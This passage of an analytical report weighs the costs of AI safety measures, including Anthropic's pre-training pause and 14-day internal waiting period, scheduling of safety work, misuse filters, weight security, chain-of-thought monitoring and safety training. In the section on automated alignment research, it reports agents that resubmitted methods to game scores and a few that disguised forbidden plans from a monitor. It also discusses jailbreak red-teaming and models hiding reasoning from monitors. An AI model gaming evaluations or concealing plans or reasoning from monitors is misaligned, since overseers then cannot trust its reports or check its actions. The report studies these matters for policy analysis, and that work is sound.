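| 3 months | 16 days |
| 6 months | 7 days |
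| 9 months | 3 days |
| 12 months | 1 day |

The setback from a pause shrinks over time because later training soon far exceeds the training the developer missed. A year after the pause, the six weeks of missed training would have made up only about 1% of the total, since it would have used older algorithms and fewer chips.

The calculation probably overstates how easily a developer can catch up after a pause. A capability that depends on a new model trained from scratch cannot arrive before that model is ready. A late model also gives less help to the researchers who would have used it.

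### A wait that repeats with every model

A waiting period works differently because it applies to each new model. While they wait, researchers continue with the previous model, so they lose only the advantage the new one would have given them. If it would have made their work 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back a little over a day. That setback also delays the next model, which then has its own waiting period.

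A simple equation shows how these losses build up. Let C be the capability of the newest model, on a scale where the speed of research is proportional to the capability of the model that researchers are using. With a waiting period w, they are using the model that was newest a time w ago, so

dC/dt = r × C(t − w)

where r is a constant. Suppose that without a wait C would double every three months, and that some milestone requires a 16-fold increase, which would take a year. With a 14-day wait the developer reaches the milestone about 36 days late, and with a 60-day wait about 134 days late.

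The 14-day rule adds about nine days to each doubling, and nearly the same amount whether a doubling takes three months or a year. The total delay therefore depends mostly on how many doublings the developer has left. Each extra day of waiting adds slightly less delay than the one before, because a slower loop leaves a smaller gap between the newest model and the one in use.

### The AI Futures Project's estimates

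The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, has estimated the effect of both measures with a much more detailed model. In the model, AI systems gradually take over AI research, including the judgement about which experiments to run, and progress speeds up as they improve. Lifland (2026) reports results for two milestones in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, which can fully automate AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the best human team without any AI. The second milestone, a top-expert-dominating AI, comes later and can automate nearly all white-collar work.

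In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model separately to find the delay to superintelligence. The 60 to 90 days in the table is the period Amodei wants the law to require.

| Measure | Milestone | Median effective delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training postponed by six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
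| 14-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Top-expert-dominating AI | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

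The 14-day wait therefore sets a developer back several times as much as the six-week postponement. The two simple calculations above give similar figures. In them, the setback from the postponement shrinks to about three days after nine months, while the setback from the 14-day wait grows to 36 days. The match is partly luck, since both calculations depend on the growth rates chosen.

Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of waiting. He also stresses that the figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions. These figures assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to an AI model, which he calls generous. The estimates for the 14-day wait assume that Anthropic keeps to it throughout takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds itself up, but the company has only promised an experiment.

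The delay depends partly on whether the rule covers checkpoints, the many intermediate versions of a model that a developer produces during training. If it covers only the finished model, researchers might work with a late checkpoint that is almost as good. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes applying the wait to each checkpoint separately and starting it when the developer files a fingerprint of the checkpoint's weights with an auditor. The delay also depends on what the developer would have done anyway. If staff would normally test a new model for a week before anyone used it for research, a 14-day wait adds only seven days.

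### How far to trust the model

The AI Futures model recently underestimated AI progress. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November 2026. They then revised their forecasts to be earlier, so that all of them put the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They warned that they had written the update quickly and that it might contain errors.

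Other people's versions of the model give very different dates. ronbodkin assumes that AI systems improve slowly at judging whether a result that looks good on a test has any real value. If this ability improves at a sixth of the rate that the AI Futures Project assumes, top-expert-dominating AI arrives in February 2029 instead of June 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, argues that small changes in acceleration can shift such dates dramatically.

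The delay from a wait may be less uncertain than the date a milestone arrives. In the simple loop above, a 14-day wait makes each doubling take about nine days longer whether progress is fast or slow, so a forecaster could be wrong by a year about the date and still be roughly right about the delay.

A more serious doubt is whether AI systems contribute enough to research for the loop to matter. In Whitfill and colleagues' main model, only compute limits the search for better algorithms, so AI systems add nothing to it and a waiting period of any length would have no effect. That assumption seems too extreme for late 2026, because METR's researchers attributed much of Anthropic's acceleration to help from AI. But if METR overestimated that help, the delays in the table are probably too long.

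Gould and Bostock's results do not independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same model. The AI Futures Project also advocates an immediate pause in AI research followed by an international agreement, so a finding that six weeks achieves almost nothing supports its own position. However, the group did find a worthwhile effect for the 14-day wait, which is Anthropic's policy.

### Amodei's "substantial" six weeks

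WPXI reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" and compared it with the leads of a few months between American companies. His comparison uses the nominal delay. Lifland instead measures how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, and by that measure the delay is small.

In the earlier model of a level race for a $100 billion prize, with a standard deviation of three months, finishing six weeks late costs a developer $19 billion. Finishing two or three days late costs about $0.9–1.3 billion, close to the price of the $1 billion safeguard. The 14-day wait costs $6–12 billion if it delays the finish by two to four weeks. So if the prize goes to the first company to automate AI research, the pre-training delay is more like a moderate fixed cost than lost time, and the 14-day wait, though it seems minor, is much more expensive.

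Amodei's description fits the next product better. Customers may get the new model two to six weeks late, in a market where the median model has held first place for about seven weeks. Anthropic had other new models to sell in the meantime, having released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI, but this is weak evidence that the delay did little to set the company back. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, as Tech Trenches points out, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about a delay of more than a month.

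A broader pause would probably delay a developer by closer to the pause's full length. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls "a real competitive cost". The company does not estimate the delay in weeks, but researchers who cannot train or evaluate their best models have fewer ways to make progress during a pause than Anthropic's researchers had in November.

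### What builds up during a pause

Catching up after a pause reduces the setback to a developer, but it also makes the pause less useful for safety. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" to mean the extent to which leading labs could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to. During a pause in training, the overhang consists of the algorithms and chips that accumulate without being used for training.

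AI Impacts argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if somebody lifts or evades it suddenly and progress can return largely to where it would have been without the restriction. If a government relaxes a limit gradually, developers catch up gradually too. If the pause also held back research and the chip supply, they have less to catch up on.

Anthropic's postponement meets both conditions to some degree, since the company decides when to start training and continues its research until then. In the continuous-training calculation, effective compute grows about 47% faster than usual when training resumes, then slows toward its usual rate over the following months. The developer is set back only a little, but people outside the company also get little extra time, and they see a burst of progress after a quiet period.

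*AI pause will likely backfire* argues that a pause is probably harmful insofar as it makes sudden jumps in capability more likely, because almost all of the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from fast transitions. This objection has some force against a pause of several years that ends overnight, but much less against Anthropic's pause, where the accumulated jump equals about six weeks of ordinary progress at a single company.

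Overhang also affects which step a rule should block. annawang chose to restrict the internal use of new models rather than their training, partly because delaying training creates an overhang of algorithms. The 14-day waiting period on internal use does not store up progress in the same way, because researchers working with an older model make fewer discoveries rather than saving them for later.

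### Pausing early or late

The value of a pause also depends on when it comes. In Owen Cotton-Barratt's account, the safety tax changes with the capability of the system, so a developer may need very little extra time at one level and a great deal at another. Suppose a developer has a lead of 12 weeks, and making its models safe takes one week at the first level of capability, nine at the second and two at the third. Its lead is just long enough for all three. If it spends six unnecessary weeks at the first level, and those weeks count in full against its lead, it will have only five weeks left for the second level, which takes nine.

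If the effective delay of the early pause fades to three days, however, the developer still has about ten and a half weeks of its lead when it reaches the second level, enough for the nine weeks it needs there. An early pause in pre-training therefore uses up less of a lead than its length suggests. It also provides no extra time at the second level, where the developer needs it most. By then, the developer benefits only from work that staff finished during the pause and that is still useful. Stronger protection for model weights should still help a year later, but alignment methods designed for today's models may not work on much more capable ones.

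AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists the argument that a developer might do best to keep going until it is close to building a risky system and pause then, because safety work is probably most useful just before that point. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* adds that pausing and resuming before the critical period may not add time within that period, and may even reduce it.

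It is hard to know when the critical period will start. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues expected one in 2027. A developer that had planned its pause around the August forecast could have missed the entire period. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore favors slowdown measures that a regulator can adjust as it learns more, such as a cap on compute that rises at a variable rate.

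A waiting period sets a developer back hardly at all while AI systems contribute little to research, and more as each new model speeds up the work. Lifland estimates that the 14-day rule delays a developer by about two weeks on the way to a superhuman AI researcher, and by about two more weeks between there and top-expert-dominating AI.

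## Running safety work alongside development

A developer can do much of its safety work while a model is still in training, without necessarily adding delay. Any remaining delay depends on the order in which the tasks must be done.

### The critical path and slack

A project plan lists each task, its length and the tasks that have to come before it. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent tasks, and it sets the earliest date the project can finish. A task outside that chain has slack, which is how long it can overrun without delaying the project. If builders need ten weeks to put up the walls of a house and a supplier needs six weeks to make the kitchen, the kitchen has four weeks of slack. Paying the supplier to hurry would not finish the house any sooner. If the kitchen takes five weeks longer than planned, the house is one week late.

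A safety task delays a release only if it lies on the critical path or overruns its slack. Ten weeks of work on a filter may therefore cause no delay, while a two-day check that everyone has to wait for delays the release by two days.

### The same work in 39 weeks or 25

Suppose a developer needs 20 weeks to train and finish a model and 19 weeks for safety work: ten to build safeguards, four to test checkpoints, three to test the finished model and two to repair the faults those tests find. If the developer starts the safety work only when the model is finished, and does one task at a time, it releases the model at week 39.

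In this scenario, separate teams build the safeguards and test the checkpoints during training. The model and its safeguards must both be ready by week 20 because the final tests cover them together. The first checkpoint worth testing appears in week 12.

| Task | Length in weeks | Start | Finish | Slack in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and finishing the model | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Safeguards | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
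| Checkpoint tests | 4 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Final tests | 3 | 20 | 23 | 0 |
| Repairs | 2 | 23 | 25 | 0 |

The release now comes at week 25, so the same work causes five weeks of delay instead of 19. In the earlier model of a level race for a $100 billion prize, with a standard deviation of three months, this would cut the cost of the delay from over $40 billion to about $15 billion if the release date decides the race.

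Suppose there is a 30% chance that later training changes the model so much that the testers have to repeat the checkpoint tests on the finished version. Repeating them would add four weeks, so the expected delay is 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2 weeks, although the developer will lose either five weeks or nine. If the testers notice the problem by week 16, they can repeat the tests within their four weeks of slack and lose no time. A second team could also repeat the tests alongside the final tests, in which case the release would slip by only one week.

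Plans with many parallel tasks also tend to finish later than each task alone would suggest. If the model, the safeguards and the checkpoint tests each have an independent 90% chance of being ready by week 20, there is only a 73% chance that all three will be ready by then.

Parallel tasks may also need the same people. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first staff Anthropic moved from building models to safety work were reassigned indefinitely. If a similar move slowed development in the example by 10%, the model would be ready after 22.2 weeks and the delay would grow from five weeks to 7.2.

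### Which tasks need the finished model

The largest savings come from tasks that can start before the model is finished.

| Task | Earliest start | Needs the finished model? |
|---|---|---|
| Security for the weights | Before training | No |
| Designing tests | Before training | No |
| Output filters | Before or during training | Only for final adjustments |
| Tests on early checkpoints | When a usable checkpoint exists | No |
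| Final tests | When training ends | Yes |
| Repairs to the finished model | When the tests find a fault | Yes |
| Observation in use | When staff or customers start using the model | Yes |

The last three tasks determine the minimum delay, and spending more can only partly reduce it. More testers and machines might cut the final tests from three weeks to two, but a test in which an agent works on a single project for ten days takes ten days however many machines are available. The five weeks in the example may also be optimistic, because the developer releases the repaired model without retesting it. A full retest would add three weeks.

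Developers can work on security without the finished model, but the protections have to be in place before training starts, because thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist. Security work could therefore delay the pre-training of Anthropic's next model. A developer can avoid such a delay only by starting this work during the previous model's cycle.

Even a task on the critical path may delay development less than it seems to if the schedule already had a gap. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training some other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. If so, the six-week postponement slowed development little or not at all. Another commenter thought an employee would probably reveal it if the postponement were a pretence.

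### What checkpoint tests can and cannot establish

Checkpoint tests can fit into the development schedule and also save time, since developers have less training to discard when they find a fault early. Anthropic lost only three days of training to reward hacking in Mythos Preview, but might have had to discard much more if it hadn't found the problem until the final tests.

Tests on an early checkpoint are better at finding dangers than at ruling them out. If the checkpoint can already help someone build a weapon, the finished model probably can too, because training usually adds abilities. But the finished model may still succeed where the checkpoint failed, since reinforcement learning now takes up a large part of training and may add many abilities that the checkpoint lacks.

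Outside testers ran into this problem with GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), from which the evaluator METR later grew, had experimented with the model before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* repeats the conclusion that these experiments were not enough to reliably judge the released model's dangerous abilities. ARC would have needed to test the final version and fine-tune it (train it further), since fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions do not.

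A developer can still use checkpoint results to shorten the final tests. Testers who already have working tests and earlier scores can start the day training ends and concentrate on what has changed. But some final tests are always necessary, and a developer that skips them because of a good checkpoint result saves time by accepting more risk.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Outside testers often have less time than the developer's own staff. In the example, a tester who first sees the model when training ends has three weeks. One who already works inside the company can spend the 20 weeks of training learning how the developer builds and monitors the model.

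Anthropic began an arrangement of this kind in October 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Amodei had said in his September essay that such evaluators should help assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models. This matters for the schedule because an evaluator can examine a pipeline months before the model exists.

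NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrowly scoped reviews and needs approval to publish them.

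According to NDTV, AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to advance the technology safely without slowing it down. This is plausible for the evaluators' daily work, which runs alongside development, but less so if they find something serious, because the developer then has to choose between a delay and a known risk.

Some outside reviews cause no delay because no release depends on them. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report Anthropic had published in August. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whole companies instead of single models, and METR intends to repeat it periodically, regardless of release dates. Such reviews can improve the next model's safeguards or reveal a bad practice that affects several models. They can't catch a fault in a particular model before its release unless they happen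 to take place at the right time.

Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that they will spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners. Krell works for a security vendor and does not claim inside knowledge of the arrangement, but his concern about numbers is reasonable. Money is probably not the main obstacle to adding people, since METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Few people have both the expertise in frontier models and the independence from the companies that evaluators need.

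Zvi Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. He also doubts that outside tests have any consequences. More access would give evaluators more time to find a fault, but it would not require companies to wait for a fix.

### A filter that held up releases

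Misuse filters are normally easy to build alongside a model, but in 2026 they held up some of Anthropic's launches. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

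Anthropic postponed pre-training by six weeks. CyberScoop mistakenly applies that figure to the release delay, which Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* treats as a separate decision. Amodei tied the end of the release delay to the quality of the classifiers instead of a date, so its length is uncertain. The delay also did not stop every launch, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes.

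The same thing can happen in the worked example. The safeguards are expected to take ten weeks and have ten weeks of slack. If they turn out to need 24 weeks, they are ready four weeks after the model, and the release slips from week 25 to week 29. The safeguards are then on the critical path, so each further week of work delays the release by a week.

A developer cannot easily foresee how good a filter must be, because the standard rises with the model's abilities, and the developer learns what those are only as training proceeds. A filter that was good enough for the last model may fail for the next. The developer can allow for this uncertainty by starting early or by building a stricter filter than it expects to need, though a stricter filter wrongly blocks more requests.

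Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying that the company limited the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Limited use lets staff observe the model without giving everyone access at once. Like a waiting period, it may slow progress more than a hold on release would.

Faults found this late are the hardest to act on. By week 23 of the example, the developer has spent nearly all of the model's budget and may have promised customers a release date. A rival's launch makes each further week of delay more expensive. Managers may then tolerate a fault they would have repaired without argument in week 13, or cut the remaining tests short.

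Anthropic's release hold is evidence that a company can resist this pressure. But Anthropic had other new models to sell, and a company with only one product ready might have chosen differently. Amodei attributes risk partly to whether a model's developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". If developers do more of their testing during training, they discover fewer faults under pressure.

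### Agents that do alignment research

AI agents could shorten the safety tasks that remain on the critical path. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested whether agents can repair known faults in a model without human guidance.

The study covered ten kinds of failure:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false belief
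- compliance with jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in data
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and submitted the code to a monitor. If the monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum.

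Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. A method that raised a model's score on a benchmark from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap. For each failure, they combined the results from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. If a method closes 50% of the gap on one benchmark and 8% on another, the ordinary average is 29% but the geometric mean is 20%. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

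The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top-ranked method for each also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements were often far from complete. In two comparison runs on sycophancy, for example, the full system closed 23% and 29% of the gap.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to develop an idea. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the GPUs, while one researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

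The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents did so repeatedly. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it overstates their performance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the result as a direct contest. A fairer conclusion is that agents can quickly try many repairs for a fault that people already know how to measure.

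A further experiment is closer to a developer's real schedule. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training but had not gone through most of Anthropic's usual process. In about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set gave the checkpoint an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. The agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the difference in overall alignment may be larger than seven points.

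If agents could make the repairs in the worked example in sixty hours, or two and a half days, the delay would fall from five weeks to about 3.4. If they worked on checkpoints during training, some repairs might add no delay. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A repair to an early checkpoint might wear off by the end of training and need to be repeated.

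### Whether safety work speeds up as much as capability work

Automation also speeds up model development. If development speeds up more than safety work does, the slack disappears. The next table shows the worked example with different speeds.

| Speed of work | Development | Safeguards | Final tests and repairs | Delay | Delay as a share of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 20 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 25% |
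| Development twice as fast | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 5 weeks | 50% |
| Development four times as fast | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | 200% |
| All work four times as fast | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 1.25 weeks | 1.25 weeks | 25% |

When development becomes twice as fast, the safeguards are ready at the same time as the model and cause no delay. When it becomes four times as fast, they are ready five weeks after the model, and the total delay doubles even though the safety work has not changed.

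Safety work may speed up less than capability work. The agents in Anthropic's study could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training and ended in a score. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them reliably may take many long runs. They therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running, but have not shown that this would close the gap.

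Some safety work has no reliable score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results people find hard to judge. An automated programme could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither humans nor other agents notice, and the developer would wrongly believe it had succeeded. They see this danger even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. To guard against it, people would have to check the results slowly, which would use up some of the time saved by automation.

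The agents in Anthropic's study sometimes cheated. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, most of them for resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The evidence so far therefore suggests that automated safety work can speed up the repair of faults developers can already measure, but not yet that it will keep pace as a whole with automated capability work. Capability progress also has slow steps, such as long training runs and waits for new chips, so the gap may be smaller than the table's third row implies.

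### Research that needs later models

Some safety research has to wait until the models it concerns exist. Amodei uses this argument to explain why he saw little point in a pause in 2023, when models could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying the alignment of those models to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria, but he considers current models an almost endless source of insight.

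The comparison goes too far, because OpenAI could reuse much of the code and data from aligning GPT-3 when aligning later models. But the general point holds for failures that weaker models never show. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that when safety work is automated, the agents have nothing to improve if nobody has seen a failure, because no benchmark for it exists. They propose training a model on past generations of AI to forecast the next generation's new failures, so that researchers could prepare tests in advance.

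Until such forecasts work, research on new failures cannot begin before the new model arrives. Anthropic's 14-day wait gives that research a short head start because, according to Business Today, safety staff can use a new model as soon as the company has approved it for internal use. Two weeks is long enough for many short experiments, but not for a study that needs several ten-day runs in succession.

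## Safety practices paid for mainly in money, compute and performance

Developers who plan ahead can protect a model's weights, filter misuse, monitor their systems and do safety training without postponing the model's release. The same is true of interpretability research, risk reports and most outside audits. These practices take money, compute and staff time, and sometimes reduce the model's capability. Anthropic has published good figures for its filters, but estimates for most other practices are much rougher.

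### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can strip out its safeguards. To prevent this, a developer has to secure the machines that hold the weights, the software on those machines and the staff with access to them. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported in spring 2025 that Anthropic would build an in-house security team, give employees different clearance levels and search its offices for surveillance equipment. The company has since added restricted computing clusters. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

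That number is hard to convert into a cost because an issue might be an outdated software library or an open route to the model weights. If each issue took an engineer a day to fix, the repairs would take about 80 years of work, or $80 million at $1 million per engineer per year. That is a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it went public. The actual cost may be lower, since AI now does much of the searching.

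Security measures can also cause delays. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that the pre-training delay Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus was meant to better protect its weights and intellectual property. OpenAI's president told an interviewer that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The pause probably delayed products more than research.

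Access restrictions may slow researchers a little every day, because they can no longer open whatever code or data they like. If, for illustration, the restrictions made all research 2% slower, a year's progress would take about a week longer. Such a small, permanent slowdown would be easy to overlook.

### Misuse filters

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to stop jailbreaks, mainly those that extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The filters added 23.7% to the compute needed to answer queries. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, but this estimate is imprecise because the increase amounts to only 19 conversations.

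A developer that spends $10 billion a year on answering queries would pay almost $2.4 billion a year for such a filter, more than twice the price of the one-off safeguard in the earlier race model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the compute and the refusals together made the system less practical to deploy.

The replacement works in two stages. The first is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it produces each word. The probe adds little computation because the model produces these numbers anyway. For an open model with 27 billion weights, the probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate filter with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion. The probe sends roughly 5.5% of traffic to a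 second classifier that uses more compute, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted combination of the two scores.

The new system uses 3.5% as much compute as the older one. If the older one still added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model it protects, the new one would add about 0.8%, and the developer's annual bill for the safeguard would fall from $2.4 billion to $83 million. This conversion is rough because Cunningham and colleagues measured compute against their own version of the older system, not against the protected model.

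The new system cut refusals by about a third in a like-for-like comparison. It flagged 0.05% of queries during a month of real traffic, while Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system refused 0.073%. Comparing with the original 0.38% overstates the improvement. Some of the new system's refusals were presumably correct, so the share of harmless queries it blocked is below 0.05%.

The cheaper system also seems more secure. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions. Anthropic has in effect replaced most of a running cost with a fixed engineering cost, which is a good trade for a company with many customers.

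A filter with a low average refusal rate can still make a model much less useful to a few users. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports complaints from security specialists that Anthropic's recent models refuse almost anything to do with cybersecurity, even for defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, a commercial model's safeguards blocked the platform's own investigators, who switched to an open Chinese model. Suppose that one query in 10,000 comes from people like these and a filter blocks half of those queries. The overall refusal rate rises by only 0.005 percentage points, but the product is close to useless for those users. The published refusal rates come from filters for weapons of mass destruction, so they are weak evidence about cyber filters.

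A weak filter can cost more than a strict one. In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the US government barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic blocked access for everyone. Customers had no access for two and a half weeks, according to Investor.bg's *Anthropic се споразумя с администрацията на Тръмп за възстановяване на достъпа*, a Bulgarian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Anthropic restored access after adding a safeguard that it said stopped the technique 99% of the time.

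### Monitoring reasoning and actions

A monitor is usually a second model that checks what an AI agent does and flags anything suspicious. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the monitor can read that too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors did far better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs.

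Most of the cost is compute. OpenAI said its new monitoring added 20% overhead in August 2026, many times that of Anthropic's newer filter, although the two do different jobs. In The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that monitoring has real costs, which will slow developers' progress.

Developers may also have to give up some capability to keep the reasoning readable. OpenAI compared models of different sizes at the same level of ability. A smaller model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly, presumably because the larger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out. Choosing the smaller model takes more compute and loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. For example, if the smaller model costs a third as much per token but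 needs six times as many tokens, the running cost doubles. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and tested it only on mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI also did not count the extra time users would wait for an answer.

The tax may grow as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes let models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A base model is what pre-training produces, and researchers measure its quality by perplexity, or how badly it predicts the next piece of text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more hidden reasoning. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a looped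 architecture, which can strengthen this effect.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) recommends that developers consider monitorability when they make such design decisions. A company that follows this advice may have to reject an architecture that would have made its model more capable. The company could only estimate how much capability it had given up, and nobody outside the company would know.

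*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its answer. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models that other researchers had trained with methods that can make reasoning less readable, such as training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The extra stage is a fixed cost for each model. If it works on frontier models, it could reduce how much performance developers have to give up, but it would have to keep working as base models need to write down less and less of their reasoning.

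### Safety training

Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and it can make the model worse at other things. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the resulting safety tax on reasoning as

T = max(J₀ − J, 0)

where J₀ is the model's average score on reasoning tasks before safety training and J is its score afterwards. A model that falls from 70% to 55% has paid a tax of 15 points. One that rises to 72% has a tax of zero, so the formula cannot record a benefit.

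*Safety Tax* (2025) tested whether further training could restore the safety of two open reasoning models that reasoning training had made less safe. Training on a dataset of direct refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.16 points for DeepSeek-32B and 14.64 points for LIMO. Training on SafeChain, a dataset whose examples include reasoning about safety, lowered accuracy less but left the models less safe than the direct refusals did.

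Much of this loss may come from the training examples. They usually come from another model or from people, so they differ from what the model being trained would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite them in the model's own style. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher with the direct refusals and 21.2% higher with a second dataset. Models also lost more reasoning ability when the examples were further from their own style.

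Sun and colleagues change the training method instead. Each training step moves the model's weights in some direction, and the direction that most improves safety may make reasoning worse. If g_s and g_r are the gradients for safety and reasoning (the slopes that training follows) and η is the size of the step, the tax from one step is approximately

−η × (g_s · g_r)

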